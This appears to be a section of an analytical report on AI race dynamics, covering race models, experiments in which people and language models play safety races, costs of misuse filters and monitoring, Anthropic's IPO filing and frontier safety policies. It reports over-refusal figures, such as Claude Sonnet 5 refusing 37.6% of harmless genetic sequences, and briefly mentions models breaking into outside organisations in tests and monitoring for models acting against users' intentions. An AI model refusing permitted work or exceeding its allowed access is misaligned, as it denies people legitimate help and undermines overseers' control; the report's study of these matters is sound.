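If safety puts a developer at a disadvantage, a government or investor might make up the difference. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine this by changing the price of computing power in a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. Its safety level is

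*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*),

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety and *p* is its performance. *A* reflects how productive safety work is, and *α* (unrelated to the profit rate above) reflects how well safety improves with more computing power. The safety tax enters through *θ*. When *θ* is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

Cheaper computing power for everyone can make the race more dangerous. Performance grows with computing power with a similar exponent, *β*, and a lower price reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a price cut leads developers to double their spending on both safety and performance. If *θ* is 0.5, safety rises by 19%. If *θ* is 2, it falls by 29%, because the added danger from more capable systems outweighs the extra safety work.

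A large enough subsidy to one developer improves safety. When its rivals can barely compete, the developer no longer needs to put everything into performance and can maintain a high level of safety. A small subsidy may reduce safety by intensifying the race. A large subsidy works only if the developer cares about winning but not about how soon it wins. It would also create a near-monopoly.

Supporting the more careful developer does not reliably help. Jensen and colleagues find that supporting it is better than supporting its competitor when the two disagree greatly about how hard safety is to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. It can be worse when they disagree only slightly, or when they differ because the careful one expects a disaster to harm it more. The less careful rival responds to the subsidy by cutting safety to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to compensate.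 Subsidising the less careful developer would relieve the pressure on it, while the careful one would keep most of its precautions anyway.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. The results are still a reason to doubt that investors make the industry safer simply by giving more computing power to the company with the best safety record, because developers in the model can use cheap computing power for speed as easily as for safety. The researchers suggest studying contracts that offer a discount in return for a promised level of safety, which would limit how much of the subsidy goes toward speed.

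## Experiments in which people play out a race

The race models make assumptions about how competitors respond to one another. A few researchers have tested such responses by having people play out a small race and paying them according to how it ends. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the most direct test. Han also co-wrote the evolutionary model of short and long races.

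The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between June 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

### The rules and the money

Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Each point was worth 2 pence, so the prize was £2, the same as the flat fee for taking part.

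The rounds themselves paid very little. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore always earned a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, a difference worth less than 3 pence.

At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

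Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 60%, and in the first round A plays Safe and B plays Unsafe. A earns 0.6 points and B earns 2.4, which puts B half a step ahead. If both then play Safe until the race ends after five rounds, B finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. B's risk of a setback is 12% (a fifth of 60%), so B's expected earnings are about £1.87, while A earns 9 pence from the race. If A instead plays Unsafe once, in the second round, the two finish level, each with a 12% risk and expected earnings of about 99 pence.

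If both had played Safe throughout, each would have earned £1.10. B's single Unsafe choice was therefore very profitable as long as A did not respond, and it would have been profitable even with a maximum risk of 90%.

### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general taste for risk to affect their choices. To measure that taste, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70 points.

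Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were about as common at 90% as at 60%, and the gamble a person picked did not predict how they raced. The table compares the groups. Its last column gives the predictions of an evolutionary model of the same game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed. The expected earnings are averages over the possible race lengths.

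| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 1.9% |

People responded much less to the risk than the model predicted. At 90% risk, a pair that always played Unsafe would lose almost nine-tenths of what it could have earned by staying Safe, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The higher rate of Unsafe choices at 10% risk is hard to interpret because Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the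 differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The rival's last move predicted Unsafe choices more strongly than falling behind did, although the paper's title attributes them to falling behind. For a player who has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option next, they estimate that seeing the rival choose Unsafe raises the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50% to about 65%, and that being a full step behind after both chose Safe raises it to about 57%. A player falls a full step behind after two rounds of playing Safe against Unsafe.

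The estimated effect of falling behind is also fragile. It is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. It applies only after both players have chosen Safe. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This reversal may hide a real response to falling behind, because people who like Unsafe tend to get ahead by choosing it.

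Even the effect of the rival's move shrinks by about half, to the edge of significance, in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. That analysis allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe throughout. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, analysed the same data with a different statistical method and again found that the rival's previous choice was the best predictor. When they sorted participants by style of play, half fell into a group that tended to start aggressively and reciprocate, and only 5.6% into one that mainly played catch-up. The grouping was loose, but it fits better with people matching their rivals than with people panicking when they fall behind.

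If companies cut safety mainly because they are behind, a leader has room to be careful, and the danger comes from the companies trying to catch up. If they mainly copy one another, one company's visible shortcut could spread to the others, including the leader, but visible caution might spread too.

### How far the result carries

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself increased risk-taking. That would require a comparison group whose members developed the technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han also did not assign anyone to be behind. Players fell behind through their own choices and their rival's, so the researchers describe their estimates as associations rather than causal effects.

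The rules also make risk unusually attractive to a player who is losing, because the unsafe option earns more in every round and its danger applies only if the player catches up. In reality, a developer in third place can still release a model that causes a disaster.

The experimenters also set the penalty for falling behind. Half a step was enough to lose the whole £2, whereas second place in the AI market is still valuable. The experiment can show how people respond when a small lag is ruinous, but not whether a few weeks' delay is anything like ruinous for an AI company, which is the main point in dispute.

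Unlike an anonymous player, a company's board also answers to investors who may want speed and to regulators who may punish recklessness, and the company's researchers can resign. The board has months to deliberate and can talk to its rivals, while participants had two minutes for each decision and could not communicate. These differences could make the figure for companies higher or lower, so the 56% cannot be treated as a minimum or a maximum for corporate behaviour.

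The setback also affected only the Unsafe winner, who could lose their own earnings. People might take more care if their choices endangered strangers, or less if strangers bore most of the loss. An appendix to *To Regulate or Not* examines a version of the evolutionary model in which one player's disaster also takes away some or all of a safe rival's gains. This made little difference to behaviour in short races. The version still omits harm to the public.

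### When everyone shares the loss

Another family of experiments includes shared harm but no race. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats the original version, in which six people each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, each person can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever money they have left; otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

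An equal share of the target is €20. At a 90% risk, each member keeps €20 if the group pays in full, and can expect to keep €4 if the group pays nothing. Only about half the groups at that risk reached the target. Most groups failed at the lower risks, which is less surprising, since at 10% a person who pays nothing can expect to keep €36.

These groups failed although no one was trying to finish first. This supports the argument that shared harm can reduce spending on safety even when there is no prize for speed.

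The game also distinguishes falling behind the other players from ending up with less money. Suppose five people have paid €20 each and the risk is 90%. If the sixth pays too, all six keep €20. If the sixth pays nothing, the group misses the target, and the sixth expects to keep €4 while the others expect €2. The sixth is then ahead of the others but, on average, €16 worse off than if they had paid. A company in this position would pay if it cared about its own survival, but not if it cared only about its rank.

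In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play this game 3,950 times. Four of the models paid roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk, whether 10% or 100%. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk but kept paying about the same amount.

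Huynh and colleagues then simulated what would happen if agents tended to copy whichever model earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, the model that paid least took over and the group failed more often. In a population of 30, mixed at random into groups, a model that paid exactly its share did best at moderate and high risks. If the single-group result carried over to companies, investors who backed the most profitable of a few developers could reward the one that contributed least to common safety. That is a large extrapolation from a game about a shared fund, although in both cases whoever pays less within a group keeps more.

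### Language models as the companies

Language models did not consistently match people's choices when Pham and colleagues had seven of them play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. This matters because simulations with language models cost little to repeat, which makes them tempting substitutes for human experiments. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its choices depended far less than people's did on what its rival had just done.

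Some models reacted to danger much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest. Instructions could also outweigh every other factor, so a researcher could get nearly any result by changing a sentence in the prompt. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks instead of very cautious, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

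It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues audited a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected earnings only 17% of the time. The audit did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may do better.

Varying the number of companies did not settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, and adding companies also changed the payoffs.

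*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play developers, regulators and users. When users made their trust depend on how effective the regulators were, developers and regulators tended to behave worse than when users trusted them fully. This conflicts with the idea that wary customers keep developers careful. But prompts easily sway these models, so the result is a hypothesis to test on people, and only weak evidence about real customers.

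### Role-play with people who know the field

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* comes closer to the setting of a real company. Two teams usually play technology companies and two play governments, and they negotiate, spy on one another and divide their research effort between capabilities and safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three people who ran the game saw in 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. AI companies arranged four of these, and in at least ten, most players worked in AI development or governance.

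The teams playing companies generally ended up in a race. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Some signed agreements to slow down but secretly carried on. Cooperation was rare unless a government imposed it, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it.

These results are suggestive, particularly the gap between what the teams told governments and what they did, but they are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the memories of the three facilitators, who wrote up only 17 of the 43 sessions at the time. The facilitators had also helped design the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players therefore raced partly because of the rules, though the rules did not require them to mislead anyone about safety.

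## What safeguards cost and what customers, recruits and investors reward

Race models and experiments assume that being careful has disadvantages, but developers have measured the disadvantages of one kind of safeguard, misuse filters. These filters use computing power whenever a customer uses the model, and they sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic described its first filters of this type in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the company's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but they raised the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of harmless queries it refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published a year later, reports that a new version raised computing power by only about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

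The old filters were expensive because separate models had to read every exchange. In one test reported on Anthropic's alignment blog, using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to running costs. The new system first runs a simple check on calculations the main model has already made, which costs almost nothing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. This saving reduces protection because, as *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out, the stronger filter examines only the traffic that the first check flags.

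Anthropic spent at most about $3 billion on computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If filters covered all of that traffic, a 23.7% overhead would have cost up to $700 million, and a 1% overhead up to $30 million. The cost of refusals is harder to estimate. If revenue fell in proportion to refused queries, the company would have lost about $62 million at the old refusal rate and $8 million at the new one, but a customer whose work the filter keeps interrupting may cancel the whole contract.

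Refusals cluster in a few fields, so some customers encounter far more of them than average. The first filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of the questions in a harder, specialist one. If one query in a thousand were of the harder kind, these errors would add only 0.026 percentage points to the average refusal rate, but a laboratory that asked only such questions would have about a quarter of them refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce them to some extent by using more computing power.

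*BioFirewall* (2026), an outside test, found the same problem in biology. It had three Claude models screen genetic sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins, and recorded how often each model refused.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8, but it refused toxins only slightly more often, and that small difference could be due to chance. Much of the inconvenience to biologists therefore came with little extra caution about toxins. The test counts refusals from any cause, including the model's own training, so it doesn't isolate the inconvenience caused by filters.

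Some safeguards remain expensive. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its model GPT-6 Astra for signs that the model is acting against its user's or developer's intentions, and *Exstill* reports that the company describes the computing cost as significant. In August, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at 20%, close to that of Anthropic's filters before their redesign. Monitoring overhead might fall in the same way, although judging a long series of actions is probably harder than judging one answer.

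These percentages exclude the researchers' salaries, the chips used to develop a filter and any delay to a release. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's new system, about one person's working year, but building it will have taken far more. Still, safety research cut the safety tax on this measure by more than nine-tenths in about a year. A company that had economised on that research would have been left with the higher tax or a less protected model to sell. Because Anthropic published the method, its rivals can now get most of the saving for free.

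### Amodei's argument for a race to the top

Amodei sees this kind of spillover as intended. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that one careful company can make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee AI. Its good practices also attract talented people, which encourages rivals to match those practices.

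He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The influence on other companies is greatest when the careful company is also the leader, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

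Whether a rival copies a practice should depend on what the practice costs. Suppose a practice costs $20 million a year, and a rival without it loses five researchers a year as a result. If each was worth $5 million a year more than the next-best candidate, the rival gains $25 million by copying the practice and should do so. If the practice cost $1 billion a year, the rival would have to be losing 200 such researchers a year for copying to break even. Competition for recruits could therefore lead rivals to adopt filters, published tests or a larger interpretability team quite easily, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong to make them adopt a long pause.

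If Anthropic succeeds in getting every rival to adopt a safety practice, the practice would no longer give recruits a reason to choose Anthropic. Until they do, Anthropic bears the cost alone. Afterward its rivals bear the cost too, so Anthropic isn't at a disadvantage, but it needs a new practice to stand out again.

### Recruits

Amodei has seen the mechanism at first hand, but his account is weak evidence of its strength. He hears from people who accepted Anthropic's offers, and new employees have reason to give their chief executive a flattering explanation for joining. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since it justifies building frontier models at a company that considers them dangerous.

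Safety commitments have not kept people from joining AI companies. Anthropic's staff grew about 17-fold between late 2023 and June 2026, and OpenAI's grew about sixfold by March 2026. But people also join fast-growing companies for the work and the money. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and employees whose shares had risen with that valuation would have had a good reason to stay, whatever they thought of its safety practices.

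The safety motive is easiest to see in senior specialists. Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, although Schulman left within a year. These moves are evidence that a reputation for safety attracts safety researchers, but weaker evidence that losing them makes a company change its practices. OpenAI closed Leike's team after he left, and xAI, which recruited from the same pool of engineers, still had only a tiny safety team in 2025. A company loses little when safety researchers it doesn't want go elsewhere, and the engineers it hopes to hire may care less about safety.

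### Business customers

Customers can reward safety work only if they notice its effects. A bank will notice if its chatbot invents an account balance, leaks private data or refuses ordinary questions, but it is unlikely to notice whether the developer studies deception in future models. Sales should therefore encourage safety work that also improves reliability, and do much less to encourage work on catastrophic risk.

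Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that product quality matters a lot to customers. Revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards. He mainly blames a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model and a possible seasonal dip.

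If customers bought from Anthropic mainly for its reputation for safety, a few unpopular models should have mattered less. But that reputation also changed. During those months the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations in tests, a disclosure that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) links to, and some buyers may have taken that as a reason to wait. One quarter of revenue isn't enough to separate the effect of the unpopular models from the effect of the disclosure.

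Contracts might provide better evidence than sales, because they show what buyers insist on. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026) advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when a developer materially changes its promised protections, a right to a remedy and, where feasible, a right to leave the contract. His advice suggests that not every buyer already has these terms. If large customers demanded them and paid for them, a developer would lose money by cutting safety after the sale.

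Consumers may even reward weaker safeguards. Grok rose in the iPhone app rankings after xAI's engineers reportedly shifted to working on sexual features, although a free app's popularity is weak evidence of what businesses will pay for.

### What rivals have copied

Frontier safety policies are the best-known practice to have spread from one developer to others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Companies answering that request would have produced similar documents even without complaints from recruits.

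Misuse filters have spread as well. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen their traffic, and *Exstill* finds that freely available filters follow the same pattern. This is good evidence that competitors use similar safeguards, but not of who learned from whom. The companies also all face lawsuits and bad publicity if a model helps someone build a weapon.

A more recent case is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to the idea on its own in the autumn of 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then called for similar steps across the industry. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Government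 pressure therefore again came at about the same time as Anthropic's example.

Each of these practices takes some staff time and computing power and causes the developer some embarrassment, but none requires it to give up months of progress. Amodei seems to accept that setting an example won't be enough to get developers to do that, because the same essay proposes legislation to limit the speed of AI development.

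### What Anthropic told its investors

Executives risk little if their essays and interviews prove wrong, but investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 is therefore a useful check on what the company says elsewhere. The threat of lawsuits also encourages a company to list every risk its lawyers can think of, because investors who were warned have a weaker case. By Nolan's count, about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. A warning in the filing is good evidence that Anthropic thinks a cost is possible, but poor evidence of how large or likely that cost is.

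Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity. On the cover of the prospectus, it describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and introduces the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and will generally choose a majority of its directors. But the company concedes, in a passage that ABC News quotes, that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them.

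EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the delay gave Anthropic time to strengthen its defences against theft. It also reports the company's warning to investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors' and affect its revenue growth. The company adds that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with its financial performance and lower the value of its shares. Anthropic comes close to formally stating that safety spending hurts a company's competitive position, although it is the developer most associated with the opposite view. It says only that the harm may happen.

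Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that its public positions and advocacy have drawn criticism from influential political figures and may continue to do so, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It lists possible investigations, rules that officials apply to Anthropic but not to similar rivals, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company nevertheless intends to continue its political activity. These risks come from advocacy and from limits on what customers may do, so a company could triple its interpretability team without taking on any of them.

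Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, which is the one exception to the refusal to slow down alone that Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus. The company's rules for its own releases also take competitors into account. According to Rohan Sharma, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it. The extra approvals make that argument harder to use, but Anthropic can still treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to proceed.

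Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should test its resolve by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. As a crude estimate, Anthropic would forgo about $7.6 billion if a delay stopped all growth for a quarter in which revenue would otherwise have risen by another 45%. That is less than 6% of the $131 billion it had on hand in October. The estimate overstates the loss because existing models would go on winning customers, but understates it because some customers who left for a rival would not return. Anthropic would also have to pay for its computing contracts, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars, from later growth. It could probably survive such a delay, but keeping its lead would be much harder.

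Investors would have little power to punish the decision. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so shareholders who wanted more speed could sell their shares but not easily replace the management. Most shareholders also could not force the company to be more careful. Sharma notes that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting power for a year and throughout the lawsuit.

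### The price of refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest commercial loss from a safety position came from its dispute with the US government over military use. After the company refused to drop its usage limits, the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security. According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, ruling that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

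Anthropic loses the government's business directly, and could lose more indirectly because other customers may worry about depending on a supplier that the government has labelled a risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might demand extra protections in their contracts. Revenue kept growing quickly while the case was in the courts, so the damage by October cannot have been crippling, though it is unknown how much faster revenue would have grown without the dispute.

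Anthropic lost the business because it refused a particular customer's terms. It would have faced the same penalty with no safety researchers, so the loss isn't a cost of having a safety team. The episode shows that a safety position can provoke deliberate punishment, which the race models leave out, as well as an ordinary loss of sales.

Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figures. The Pentagon dispute and the security delay are documented cases that fit the claim. The claim is in tension with the race to the top, because a company that profited from every good practice would never have given anything up. The two are compatible if safety helps the business in some cases and hurts it in others, or if it attracts recruits and increases influence but reduces sales.

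### The record flotation

In its November 2026 initial public offering, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic announced when the sale closed that the underwriters had used their full option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total sale to about $93.5 billion. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day and valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

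These investors bought shares even though they had access to 94 pages of risks and a warning that safety might slow the company down, and even though the voting structure gave them almost no control. Their purchases are strong evidence against the extreme form of the competitive argument, which holds that any developer that takes on costly safety commitments can no longer compete. They are much weaker evidence that the commitments made Anthropic more valuable.

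Nobody can observe what a company would be worth without its safety spending. Anthropic's share price is equally consistent with safety having added $250 billion to a company otherwise worth $1.5 trillion or having taken $250 billion from one otherwise worth $2 trillion. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals doesn't isolate the effect of safety spending, because the few frontier developers also differ in their founders, products, investors and timing. Causation may also run the other way, since a fast-growing company can afford more safety research.

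Product quality is the most obvious rival explanation. Customers may have paid for Claude because it was good at their work, in which case investors were backing a company with a capable model that also happened to spend money on safety. But safety spending may itself have improved the model, if a reputation for caution attracted better researchers or alignment work made Claude more helpful. A study that compared only companies with equally good models would miss that benefit, but one that ignored quality would overstate the benefit of safety by including gains from unrelated engineering work.

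The share price is also a very coarse measure. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's safety research uses at most about $1 billion of computing power a year. Even if investors thought all of that was wasted and would continue for ever, at a discount rate of 5% it would reduce the company's value by only $20 billion, about 1.3% of its value at the offer price. The shares moved far more than that within weeks. They fell below $83 in the first week, according to Thomas Terrats (2026) in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and were about 45% above it on 4 December, according to Fortune.

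Now that the company is listed, researchers can look at how its shares respond when it announces a costly safety decision. If they fell much more than other AI shares after each announcement, that would suggest investors expect restraint to hurt the company. Researchers could detect a reaction to a long halt in training this way, but probably not to the hiring of another fifty safety researchers.

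## Company decisions taken with rivals in view

Share prices reflect what investors expect, but they are weak evidence of why a company's managers made a decision. A few decisions by frontier developers are better evidence, because there is a record of what the company did and the reason it gave. These decisions are not a representative sample, since companies announce their own restraint while their shortcuts tend to come out through leaks. In some cases the company names its rivals as a reason, and in others the evidence that competition played a part comes from anonymous insiders or from the timing of the decision.

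### Shorter tests before release

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the date before testers knew whether the model was safe, and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The launch was an early test of safety rules OpenAI had published the previous December. One of the newspaper's sources said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

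That September, the Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI executives wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from their larger rival. The Journal reported that testing lasted nine days and that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. The launch timing is consistent with the sources' account, but OpenAI did not give competition as a reason.

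By Gan's formula, a three-week delay lowers a developer's chance of winning the final prize by only about one percentage point, so OpenAI had little to lose in the long run by waiting. But it would have lost the chance to overshadow Google that week. Companies may therefore cut testing for a much smaller advantage than finishing first, which is what developers in the race models mostly care about.

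It is less clear that the short test period did any harm. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. In its August model card, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, a level at which its rules permitted release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Two years earlier, testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

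The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Both explanations could be true. Automation can repeat known tests very quickly, and findings from one model often carry over to a similar successor. But automation is a poor substitute for the slow exploration that turned up GPT-4's less obvious abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, wrote in its report on o3 that it had done its work in a relatively short time, which supports the claim about the schedule but doesn't show that competition was the reason.

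### Promises that depend on rivals

Written policies are better evidence of motive than leaks because the company chooses the words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development, which is the most expensive of these promises. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made some of their promises depend on what other developers do.

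OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the High level for biology if, for example, it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In the second version, published four days after the Financial Times report, the company added an exception saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

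OpenAI set several conditions for adjusting its safety requirements in response to a rival's release. It would first confirm that the release had actually changed the risk, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. METR still listed this version as OpenAI's policy in December 2025.

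OpenAI explicitly gives rivals' conduct as a reason for a step it might take in future. Its argument is about risk, not market share. Once a rival's model is available without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, because a person whom ChatGPT refuses can use the other model. This is fairly convincing for misuse but much weaker for loss of control, since one company's dangerous model does not make another's any less likely to escape.

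Even for misuse, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a major attack each year, and each further unprotected model adds half a percentage point. Five more companies could each decide that half a point was not a meaningful increase, and together raise the risk to 12.5%. If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, the least careful company would also set the level of protection that the others had to exceed, even if it had few customers.

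Google DeepMind's condition is broader, because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry and says its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasons that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer with similarly capable models uses them. For example, a thief who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal another's. The passage does not mention competition as a reason, so that can only be inferred, though a company worried about the cost of security would have reason to write the same thing. DeepMind had moved to version 3.0 by December 2025, and METR counts that version among the eight with conditions for halting development.

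Anthropic has gone furthest in separating its own duties from the industry's. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It had always reserved the right to revise this promise, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not keep similar ones. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it recommends for all developers. The role of competition in this change is well documented, since Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead.

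Under the new policy, Anthropic would still "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it were ahead of its rivals, until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe or until it had used up its lead. It would not have to wait if it were level with them. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay would last a few months at most.

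In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a similar slowdown by a firm slightly ahead lowered its payoff by only about 1.5%. Anthropic's clause thus involves a sacrifice that a leader could probably bear, and it stops applying at the point where the company would begin to fall behind.

### The steps Anthropic took alone

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second required coordination across the industry and the third across the world.

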